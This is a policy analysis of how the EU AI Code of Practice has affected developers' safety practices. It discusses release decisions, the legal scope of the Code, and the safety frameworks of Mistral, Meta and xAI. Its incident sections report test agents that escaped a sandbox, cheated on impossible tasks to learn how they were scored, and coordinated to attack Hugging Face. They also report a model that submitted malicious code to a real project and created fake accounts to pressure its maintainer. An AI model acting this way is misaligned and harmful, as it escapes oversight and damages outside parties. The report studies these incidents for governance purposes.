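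The Office can deter false statements without verifying every one, as long as companies believe it might verify any of them. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incomplete information. Companies faced no such penalty when they chose what to show the British and American institutes. But the threat of a fine is weak where a false statement is unlikely to be discovered. For now, that is true of much of what companies write about their security and about models they use only internally.

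## Release decisions and the incidents of 2026

The strongest evidence that the Code affects safety would be a signatory delaying, restricting or withholding a model and citing the Code as a reason. No clear public example has emerged. The best-known restriction since the Code came out is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and Anthropic gave other reasons for it.

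### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and found that it was far better at hacking than earlier models. Without human help, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability could help defenders repair their software but also help attackers break in.

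Anthropic says in the model's system card that this is why it released the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. The partners belonged to a programme called Project Glasswing, and Anthropic later gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic says that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic does not mention the Code in its account of the decision.

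The Code could have led to the same result. Cyberattacks are one of its four compulsory risks, so if Anthropic had judged the risk from a general release unacceptable, it would have had to restrict the model. The text that Zacherl reproduces lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a suitable safeguard. Anthropic's compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, and the footnote doesn't make clear whether that framework played a part. But a company that had built a tool for breaking into every major browser would have had good reasons to restrict it even without the Code.

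Other parts of the card show clearer signs of EU rules. Anthropic names its Irish company as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. It also says that outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for all four risks that the Code requires developers to assess. Anthropic's voluntary policy does not cover one of these risks, manipulation. The Code therefore probably influenced what outside groups tested, but there is no sign that it influenced who could use the model.

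The restriction did not apply to Anthropic's own staff. In a separate risk assessment, Anthropic reported that it used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks. Before allowing widespread internal use, it had spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems, which it had never done for an earlier model. Anthropic said it ran this check because it was concerned about the model's abilities.

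### What the lack of examples means

Some effects of the Code on releases would be hard to see from outside. A signatory must explain to the AI Office how it decided to go ahead with a model, but that explanation is confidential. A company that strengthened a filter or postponed a launch by two weeks to meet its own acceptance criteria would have little reason to announce it.

A later or narrower launch in the EU would be more visible. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release everywhere, so it is not an example. Even a clear EU delay could have other causes, such as data protection law. A proper test would compare launch dates and features inside and outside the EU for every systemic-risk model released since August 2025, not just a few prominent ones.

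Large effects would probably have become public, though, because companies that dislike EU regulation have an incentive to blame it when it keeps a product out of Europe. The lack of a public example is therefore decent evidence that the Code has not often blocked or seriously delayed a major model, but weak evidence that it has never changed the conditions of a release.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

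In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

A mistake in the test left many of the agents with impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

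Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine how the company handled the incident, so the account of its response here comes from OpenAI's technical report. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

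OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal software service that they had taken over. OpenAI took the service offline, added protections and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the following day.

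If the Code applied to these models, it required several things of OpenAI:

- **Before the break-in**, OpenAI had to keep assessing the models during development and have appropriate safeguards in place. It also had to track information that might point to a serious incident, such as the events of May and June.
- **Once it knew of its models' involvement**, it had to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days.
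- **Afterwards**, it had to check whether its Framework was still adequate, if the incident suggested that a model's risks were unacceptable. It also had to update any Model Report whose reasoning the incident had undermined, and could continue developing a model only if the risks were acceptable.

OpenAI appears to have done worst at responding to the warnings. In early July, its incident response leaders did not realise how significant the communication between agents was. Having a procedure for tracking incidents does not ensure that important information reaches the people who could stop a test.

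On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model that had caused most of the damage, along with models derived from it. This resembles what the Code requires when risks are unacceptable. But OpenAI describes the step as part of its response to the incident, and the company had never intended to release the model.

The Code is less specific about preventing such an attack. Its security appendix lists sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, but mainly to stop a model from copying its own weights. The appendix does not specify how to stop agents from attacking outsiders during a test, so that duty has to come from the Code's general requirement for appropriate safety mitigations. OpenAI had a sandbox, so having a listed measure was not enough to prevent the attack.

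### Claude Mythos 5 in a British test

The other incident happened during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and reported the case that October.

Testing a model without safeguards does not breach the Code, which tells developers to give evaluators a version of the model without safeguards where appropriate. Developers must also keep the model secure during such tests. As in the Hugging Face case, this requirement is mainly about protecting the model and offers little guidance on protecting other people from it. The Code places no duties on the institute, which controlled the test environment.

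It is unclear whether Anthropic had to report the attack. If the attack caused no serious harm, it looks more like a near miss than a serious incident, so no reporting deadline would apply. Anthropic might still have to update its Model Report. The Code lists "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's protected interests) among the tendencies that can create systemic risk. If Anthropic's case for considering Mythos 5 safe relied on the model not behaving this way, the test was a good reason to revise that case.

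### How far the Code reaches inside a company

Both incidents happened during testing, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never for sale. Whether the EU's duties covered it is disputed.

Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act's rules probably did not cover the incident. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incident-reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters points out that independent aviation investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. The most demanding AI tests take place before release, when the Act is weakest. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report incidents from such tests.

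The European Commission defines a model's lifecycle more broadly in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives a model its general abilities. Everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after release, counts as the same model. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the lifecycle.

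The Code's wording is also broad. A signatory may proceed with the "development", release or "use" of a model only if the risks are acceptable, and the glossary explicitly includes the signatory's own use. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, describes the incident duties as covering the entire lifecycle, not only deployment.

However, the Code adopts the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that a model it never releases is not a "model" under the Code. Papadatos, writing for AI Frontiers, read the Code this way from the start.

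The most likely position for each kind of model is as follows:

| Model | AI Act | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market, with further internal use or testing | Probably covered, since the Commission treats all versions as one model | Covered |
| Still in development, released later | Disputed: the Commission includes development, but Article 2(8) exempts testing before release | Signatories promise to assess risks during development |
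| Never released | Probably exempt | Unclear: the text mentions internal use, but the definition may exclude the model |

The Hugging Face attack involved more than one of these cases. Küsters discusses only the unreleased model, but some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the commercial version. The model's part in the attack was not trivial, since one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face server. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, the Commission has a fairly good argument that the model's part falls under the Act.

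Another model attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI says the model belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, released that September, but calls it a distinct model because its later training differed. Under the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, the two would count as one model if they came from the same pre-training run, and OpenAI would have had to consider the July attack when it assessed Astra. OpenAI has not said whether they share a pre-training run.

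Companies' own rules now cover some internal use of their models. OpenAI's compliance document covers models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around oversight. This resembles the wording of California's SB 53, which explicitly addresses internal use, so the state law may have influenced it more than the EU Code did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. Meta took part without having signed the Code, so outside scrutiny of internal use did not depend on signing.

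### What incidents at signatories can prove

Almost every leading Western developer has signed the Code, so most of the serious incidents at the frontier would happen at signatories whether or not the Code works. Nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without it, or how bad they would have been, so nobody can show that it had no effect.

Both incidents also took place in July 2026, before the Commission could impose fines. They show how signatories behaved when they had duties but faced no penalties, so they are weak evidence of how signatories behave under enforcement.

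Differences in disclosure also make the comparison harder. OpenAI let outside researchers study over a thousand transcripts of its agents' work and publish what they found. A company that investigated less and published nothing would appear to have a better record. If the Code leads to more reporting, the number of known incidents could rise even as safety improves.

Almost a year after signing the Code, OpenAI did not act effectively on repeated warnings that its agents were escaping their restrictions. This is a serious weakness in something the Code requires, and it is evidence against the claim that signing is enough to make a company's internal testing safe. The incidents do not show that the Code failed to change OpenAI's written commitments or what OpenAI tells the regulator.

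### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A risk assessment can be inadequate even if no incident has exposed its weaknesses. In August 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report on its models as of mid-July. In one section, Anthropic assessed the risk that a misaligned model with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It rated this risk as low, having previously rated it very low.

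METR reviewed that rating in October. It agreed that the risk was low, but found the report inadequate for ruling out misalignment.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also examined Anthropic's earlier report, from February, which rated the risk from models automating research as very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

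The August report also disclosed lapses. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including one in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Anthropic had already admitted in the Mythos Preview system card that it found oversights late in its evaluation process. These had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do and overestimating how reliably it could monitor their reasoning.

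These Risk Reports and their outside reviews come from Anthropic's voluntary policy. But METR's findings matter for the Code, because a signatory must justify its view that the risk of losing control is acceptable with a safety margin. If that justification rests mainly on the model's limited abilities, it weakens as models become more capable.

The Code's timing is a problem because a Model Report is not due until a model goes on the market. The AI Office may therefore not receive a full safety justification for a company's most capable model while staff are already relying on it. In mid-July, for example, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. The AI Office can learn something about upcoming models from the reports on earlier ones, which must describe development plans for the next six months.

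## Signatories that had no mature safety policy

Companies without a safety policy in July 2025 had to change the most to meet the Code. If the Code mainly improves the weakest safety practices, Mistral should have changed more since signing than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Campos predicted instead that the least careful companies would do as little as they could. The public evidence fits Campos's prediction better, but there is little of it and most of it concerns Mistral.

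The weaker companies had room to improve. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. The median company could triple its score, to 54 percent, by adopting its peers' best practices.

### Which signatories the safety chapter covers

The safety chapter applies only to companies with a systemic-risk model. The European Commission's page on the Code lists the signatories but not which of them have such a model, so outsiders have to estimate this from the computing power used in training.

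According to CSET, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations. A company whose largest model falls between that figure and the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 has to document it and respect copyright, but doesn't need a Safety and Security Framework.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, far more than developers normally use. Most of the smaller signatories are therefore probably out of scope.

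Mistral is a closer case. Its December 2025 model, Large 3, has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for each token, according to Mistral's model card. Training it on about 41 trillion tokens would have crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations. The amount of training data is not public, and NVIDIA's model card, *mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, lists even the type of data as undisclosed. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 chips, which would need roughly three months to reach the threshold at 40 percent of their peak speed.

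Large 4, released in October 2026, has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of NVIDIA's newer Grace Blackwell chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the cluster would pass the threshold in about a month, and training a flagship model often takes longer. Large 4 is therefore probably a systemic-risk model, and Large 3 may be one. However, a company can try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

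Amazon is probably in scope too, because it has the resources to pass the threshold and wrote its safety policy for frontier models. It is unclear whether Cohere or IBM has a systemic-risk model.

### Mistral from the Seoul summit to Large 3

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) lists Mistral, Amazon, IBM and Cohere as signatories, so all four had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most signatories, including Mistral, had not fully kept this promise.

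Mistral did not quickly publish a safety policy after signing the Code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, and Mistral is not among them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence collected until 3 June 2026, also found no public framework from Mistral. That cutoff was ten months after the AI Act's duties began and 16 months after the Seoul deadline.

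The index also covers Mistral's disclosures about Large 3, in which the institute found no mention of tests for cyberattack abilities, automated AI research, misalignment or manipulation. Some other signatories had done much more on manipulation, a risk that few companies tested for before the Code. Google had run a study with human participants for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.7 with two simulated campaigns, one to suppress voting and one to polarise a country's politics. But OpenAI did not mention any manipulation tests for GPT-5.5.

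The institute found no commitment by Mistral to notify a government of serious incidents. However, Mistral's usage policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, directs people to report violations through the help centre or by email. According to an automated summary on the same site, Mistral's product terms also require customers to report serious problems within 48 hours. Under the Code, signatories should give users and businesses a clear way to report incidents, and these arrangements may partly provide one. They do not show that anyone at Mistral separates serious incidents from ordinary complaints or reports them to the AI Office in time.

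The institute's panel gave Mistral an F overall, the lowest score of nine companies. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the grade reflects what it had published as well as what it had done. If Large 3 is not a systemic-risk model, none of these gaps breached the Code's safety chapter, but the missing framework would still break the promise Mistral made in Seoul.

Mistral's leaders have also shown little sympathy for holding models back. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief executive Arthur Mensch called the US safety debate a cover for rivals' negligence and said that Mistral would not slow down. His criticism of rivals was not unreasonable after the summer's events at OpenAI, but Mistral could make it and still publish its own safety tests.

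### How Mistral released Large 4

Mistral's release of Large 4 is the best evidence that its practices have changed. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 but held back the weights until 29 October. In between, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber abilities. The Code describes both staged access and outside testing with fewer safeguards. The institute had found no cyber testing for Large 3.

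Large 4 also needs such testing. Mistral reports that the model solves 93 percent of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. It scores 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and then patching real software flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. Mistral presents its model's willingness as an advantage for defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it.

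Mistral seems to have tested the model partly as a product. When it released the weights, it wrote that it had worked with security vendors to test the model's "strengths in vulnerability reproduction and patching". It also quoted the consultancy Booz Allen on how many flaws the model detects and at what cost. Customers need this information, but it does not measure how much the model would help a criminal.

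The model also changed during the test period. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which raised its score on a test of coding agents from 28 to 41 percent. Anyone who tested it in early October therefore tested a noticeably weaker model than the one Mistral released. Mistral may have repeated the important tests on the final version.

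Mistral's main published safety result is that Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, averaged over three public test sets. That is the highest rate among the open models Mistral compared, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The Code tells signatories to consider how they distribute a model when they judge whether its safeguards are robust, and it lists retraining as an example of an attack. For an open-weight model, how dangerous it is without refusals matters more than how often it refuses.

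Anyone running Large 4 on their own computers can also leave out separate filters such as Shieldstral. Mistral released this small model in August 2026 to check content against rules a developer writes in ordinary language, as described in SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026).

Open release also weakens the Code's last resort, which is for a signatory to restrict or withdraw a model if its risks become unacceptable. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". Stock meant to reassure customers who fear losing a model they depend on, but Mistral also could not recall the copies after 29 October, so it had to get its risk assessment right before then.

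Mistral could reasonably reply that Large 4 adds little to what attackers already have, since two Chinese open-weight models scored slightly higher in Mistral's own comparison on a cyber index. That argument belongs in a Model Report. If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model, the AI Office should have received that report around the start of the public preview, which probably counts as placing the model on the market. Only Mistral and the Office can check whether this happened.

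### Amazon, Cohere and IBM

Amazon already had a safety framework, dating from February 2025. According to METR, it sets thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and conditions for holding back a deployment but not for stopping a model's development. To follow the Code, Amazon would have to add manipulation and most loss-of-control risks, much as Microsoft did in February 2026.

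Cohere's policy deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are sensible priorities for a company that sells models to businesses. METR found that the policy had no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting development or deployment. If Cohere trained a systemic-risk model, it would need tiers for all four of the Code's compulsory risks and a rule for deciding when not to go ahead. METR's list of published policies included none from IBM.

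| Signatory | Systemic-risk model | Public policy in July 2025 | Main public change since signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Probably | None | Staged release of Large 4, with outside cyber testing |
| Amazon | Probably | Thresholds for three risks | None by December 2025, according to METR |
| Cohere | Unclear | No capability thresholds | None by December 2025, according to METR |
| IBM | Unclear | None | No policy by December 2025, according to METR |
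| OpenAI | Yes | Thresholds for three risks | Second document, with new tiers for loss of control |
| Anthropic | Yes | Thresholds for two risks | Second document, with two tiers for each compulsory risk |
| Google | Yes | Thresholds for three risks, exploratory levels for deception | Threshold and tests for manipulation |

The Future of Life Institute reports that by March 2026 Anthropic's compliance framework had two tiers even for manipulation, though Anthropic called them exploratory.

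The three companies with the most developed policies made more public changes than the four that started with less. The comparison is unfair to Amazon, Cohere and IBM because METR's list came out only five months after the Code. It also came out shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it may not include what Amazon published to meet that law.

Mistral is a more informative comparison because, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it probably had no duty to publish a framework under California's SB 53. That law covers only developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, which would take Mistral's cluster about ten months. Mistral was therefore probably subject only to the EU rules, and it had published no framework by June 2026.

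### Nothing done or nothing public

Mistral may have done much more than it has published. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries only under certain conditions, so Mistral could have sent the AI Office a full Framework, with tiers and test results for every risk it must assess, and kept it private without breaking the Code.

Mistral's missing test results are stronger evidence than its missing framework. The company publishes many scores for coding, finance, law and cybersecurity. If it had also tested its model for bioweapons risks and found nothing alarming, it would have had an obvious reason to publish that too, especially with critics calling Mistral the least safe of nine developers. But this is only an inference, since a company might keep such results private to avoid drawing attention to the subject.

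Outside testers are a better source, because any who had tested Large 4 for loss of control or manipulation could say so without revealing anything dangerous. Mistral's accounts of the release emphasise cyber testers, so it is uncertain whether outsiders have examined the other three risks.

### What small companies may do less of

The Code makes allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, an EU category for companies with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. These companies can put less detail in their Model Reports, as far as their size and capacity require. They can also ask the AI Office for support, for example in giving outside evaluators access to a model.

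Mistral may have outgrown these categories. Even a company that qualifies must assess all four risks and hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. This is sensible because being built by a small team doesn't make a model less dangerous.

Other allowances depend on the model rather than the size of the company. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) often requires state-of-the-art methods, but accepts less advanced ones if they are enough to rule out a systemic risk. This can save a developer well behind the frontier a lot of work. Mistral would find it hard to use this allowance for the risk of cyberattacks, given how it advertises Large 4.

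A small signatory can also save work by copying an existing framework. METR offers its example framework as an editable document, with sections on responsibilities, resources, incident response and record keeping already drafted. A company could insert its own name, send the result to the AI Office and appear to have caught up with Anthropic. If several signatories did this, anyone comparing the documents would see the lowest standard rise quickly, even though the companies' testing had not changed.

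Copying would still have some value. A company that adopts METR's sample cyber tier, for instance, has to run the test that the tier relies on or admit that it has not. But the company needs engineers and computing power to run a test, and a biologist to interpret a biological one.

The Code's duty to provide enough resources for managing risk should prevent companies from copying another developer's safety policy without doing the work it describes. The European Commission's October report applies proportionality to that duty, so a small company can defend having a small team but would find it harder to defend having none. The AI Office could check compliance fairly easily by asking who ran each test in a Model Report, how long it took and how much computing power it used.

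## What Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature show about the burden

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. This suggests that at least part of the Code was a real burden. If it only described what leading developers already did, signing would have required very little of them and brought some legal advantages. But companies also refuse to sign for reasons that have little to do with the work involved, and Meta and xAI did not make the same objections.

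### What the two companies said

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan said Meta refused because the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that he also argued the Code could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies.

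Kaplan did not say which measures he meant. His objection about scope had some basis, since the Code's duty to report cybersecurity breaches goes beyond the Act, but complying with that duty would cost a company of Meta's size little. His statement is evidence that Meta disliked the Code, but it gives almost no indication of which parts would have been costly.

xAI was more specific. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) carried its statement of 31 July, in which the company said that it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter. It called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. The complaint covered the Act as well as the Code, and xAI cannot escape the Act by leaving chapters unsigned.

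### The wider industry case

In early July 2025, shortly before the Code was published, European businesses asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to delay the AI Act by two years. According to GuruFocus' *Meta rejects EU AI code over legal uncertainty*, about 45 signed the request, fearing that strict rules would drive talent and capital out of Europe. The Decoder reported that Mistral was among the companies that wanted the delay, which the Commission refused.

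The letter is weak evidence about the Code because its signers wanted to postpone the AI Act itself. Mistral signed the Code soon afterwards, so a company could consider the Act premature and still prefer the Code to other ways of complying.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2503310326*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, made more concrete objections to the drafts. It criticised a documentation template, asking for bands or categories instead of precise counts, better protection of trade secrets, and a template that stayed within the limits of the Act. It also wanted the Code to set objectives without prescribing how to reach them, and warned of a "bureaucratic obstacle" at a time of low productivity growth. These complaints are about paperwork and disclosure, not about having to test models for dangerous abilities.

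There is little evidence so far for the broader claim that the Code slows development. No signatory has publicly attributed a major delay to it, though the burden could also be staff time that outsiders never see.

### Other explanations for Meta's refusal

Copyright may have contributed to Meta's refusal to sign the Code, but it cannot explain why Meta rejected the safety chapter too. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* notes that the Code asks companies not to train on pirated material and to respect creators' requests to leave their work out. Meta could have avoided these commitments and still signed the rest. According to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), it refused even after the Commission had clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters. xAI used that option 13 days later.

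Open release is a more plausible explanation, but it does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In July 2025 Meta was best known for models whose weights anyone could download, and several of the Code's safeguards are harder to apply to such models. But Mistral also releases weights, and it signed. Meta then released its first Muse Spark model as a closed model in April 2026. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Meta still planned to release the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3. If open weights had been the main obstacle, one would expect Meta to have reconsidered when it started releasing closed models, but it was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026.

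Not signing doesn't give an open developer much relief from the Act either, since the Act's open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

Kaplan's explanation, legal uncertainty, is partly convincing, since a signatory cannot be sure how the AI Office will interpret the Code's looser terms. But Article 55 of the Act is vaguer still, and it applies to Meta anyway. By not signing, Meta avoided a long list of specific promises that the Office could check one by one, and it can now argue for its own reading of a short article. A company with a large legal department could value that freedom more than the Code's predictability.

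Meta's refusal also fits its wider stance on regulation. In 2024 it signed an open letter criticising inconsistent European rules, and GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* quotes a policy researcher who noticed that no other major AI company had signed. Meta has resisted US oversight too. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a June 2026 New York Times report that Meta was the last major US developer holding out against federal review of its models. But Meta has accepted some outside scrutiny on its own terms, including METR's pilot assessment of agents used inside AI companies.

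The last two explanations together are the most plausible. Meta did not want to give a regulator detailed commitments, and it had been campaigning against EU rules for some time. Both reasons could apply whether the safety chapter was burdensome or light, so this one refusal is only weak evidence of the burden.

### What xAI chose to accept

xAI's decision is more informative because the company sorted the Code into parts. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) counts 40 measures in the whole Code, five of them on copyright. Another three are on transparency, so xAI accepted 32 of the 40 and rejected the eight that most other signatories seem to have regarded as the easier part. For xAI, at least, the costly commitments concerned training data and disclosure, not safety.

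xAI's signature is some evidence against the view that the safety chapter is very demanding, because xAI had one of the thinner safety policies among the large developers and so had more to change than Anthropic or OpenAI. But it may have signed because it expected lenient enforcement or thought it could satisfy the chapter mostly on paper, and in either case even a strict text would not have seemed burdensome. What xAI wrote after signing is therefore better evidence of the chapter's burden than the signature itself.

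### xAI's policy from August 2025 to June 2026

Three weeks after signing the Code's safety chapter, xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework that covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. It set two numerical limits, one for restricted biology and chemistry questions and one for dishonesty. On 31 December, xAI (2025) replaced it with a Frontier AI Framework, in which the company stated that it complied with California's SB 53. The new framework kept the same two categories, so five months after signing, xAI still did not list manipulation as a separate category.

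The version of 30 June 2026 is very different. xAI (2026) names all four of the Code's compulsory risks and cites the safety chapter in footnotes as the source. It promises to estimate each risk's probability and severity, add a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. Its planned Security Goal covers insiders, sophisticated non-state groups and state-sponsored attackers. That is more specific than OpenAI's public document, which names no attackers.

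These changes have a clearer link to the Code than most other changes to a company's policy. They came a month before the Commission could impose fines. SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Its filing that May listed the EU AI Act among the regulatory risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Either the prospect of fines or the share sale could have prompted lawyers to update the document.

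There are several signs that xAI adopted the Code's language faster than its substance:

- The lists of evaluation methods and information sources are nearly word for word the Code's own lists of examples. xAI writes that its evaluations "may include" these methods, so readers cannot tell which ones it uses.
- Manipulation appears among the four main risks, but only the other three get a section explaining how xAI addresses them.
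- xAI says it reviews the "risk tiers" for each category but does not set out any. The two numerical limits have also disappeared, so the new policy is closer to the Code in structure and contains fewer measurable thresholds than the old one.
- It does not mention independent external evaluators, which the Code requires by default.
- It promises probability estimates for every risk while describing loss-of-control scenarios as speculative and their probabilities as difficult to predict.

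The full Framework that xAI must give the AI Office may fill these gaps. On the public evidence, signing the safety chapter led xAI to recognise more risks and promise a more complete process, but it is uncertain how much its engineers have changed their work.

### Meta's policy after the refusal

Meta also rewrote its policy without signing the Code. The original dates from February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists a version 1.1 dated 14 July 2025, four days before Meta's refusal, but Meta's later change log omits it. The major revision came on 7 April 2026, when Meta replaced the old document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

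Meta added loss of control as a third risk domain, next to cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It made the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for decisions, and promised the director enough staff, money and computing power. It also promised to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, with the test results, Meta's reasons for releasing the model, and the time and access that outside evaluators received.

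Much of this resembles the Code, and one passage is so close that whoever drafted it had evidently read the Code. Meta will update its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence "has been materially undermined". The assessment covers how Meta develops and uses models now and over the next 12 months. The Code's rule for reviewing a Framework has the same trigger, the same two tests and the same time frame. Meta's document mentions neither the Code nor SB 53.

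The table compares the latest policy of each company with the Code.

| What the Code requires | Meta, April 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four compulsory risks | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control; nuclear and radiological risks under study | All four |
| Measurable risk tiers | Three levels, with example test scores | Mentioned but not set out |
| Independent external evaluators | "Where appropriate" | Not mentioned |
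| A Security Goal that names attackers | Internal and external attackers, in general terms | Insiders, non-state and state-sponsored attackers |
| Incident reports within fixed periods | Critical incidents "as appropriate" | Within the deadlines set by law |

Meta refused to sign the code but has published more exact thresholds than several signatories. For example, it rates a model's cyber risk as moderate or lower if the model solves less than 75 percent of simple hacking exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each. Before release, a model that has crossed the threshold for chemical and biological risks should refuse or safely answer at least 80 percent of the requests in a biology test, and at least 40 percent when testers use known methods of attack. Exact thresholds are not necessarily strict. A model could give unsafe answers to up to 60 percent of the requests under attack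 and still meet the 40 percent figure, which Meta calls illustrative.

The revision made Meta's commitments stricter in one way and looser in another. A model now reaches the "high" level if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, whereas it previously had to be uniquely capable of enabling one, so more models should need safeguards. But Meta also replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level.

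By not signing, Meta most clearly avoided the duty to assess harmful manipulation. Meta considers only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI used similar criteria when it dropped persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. Meta's cyber section covers large-scale fraud and scams, but not election interference or political influence. Signatories must assess those risks, even if some have published little about how they do so.

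Meta's framework also defines a frontier model partly by a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the Act's figure. A model trained with an amount of compute between the two thresholds could be a systemic-risk model in the EU and still fall outside Meta's policy, unless it qualified because of its abilities.

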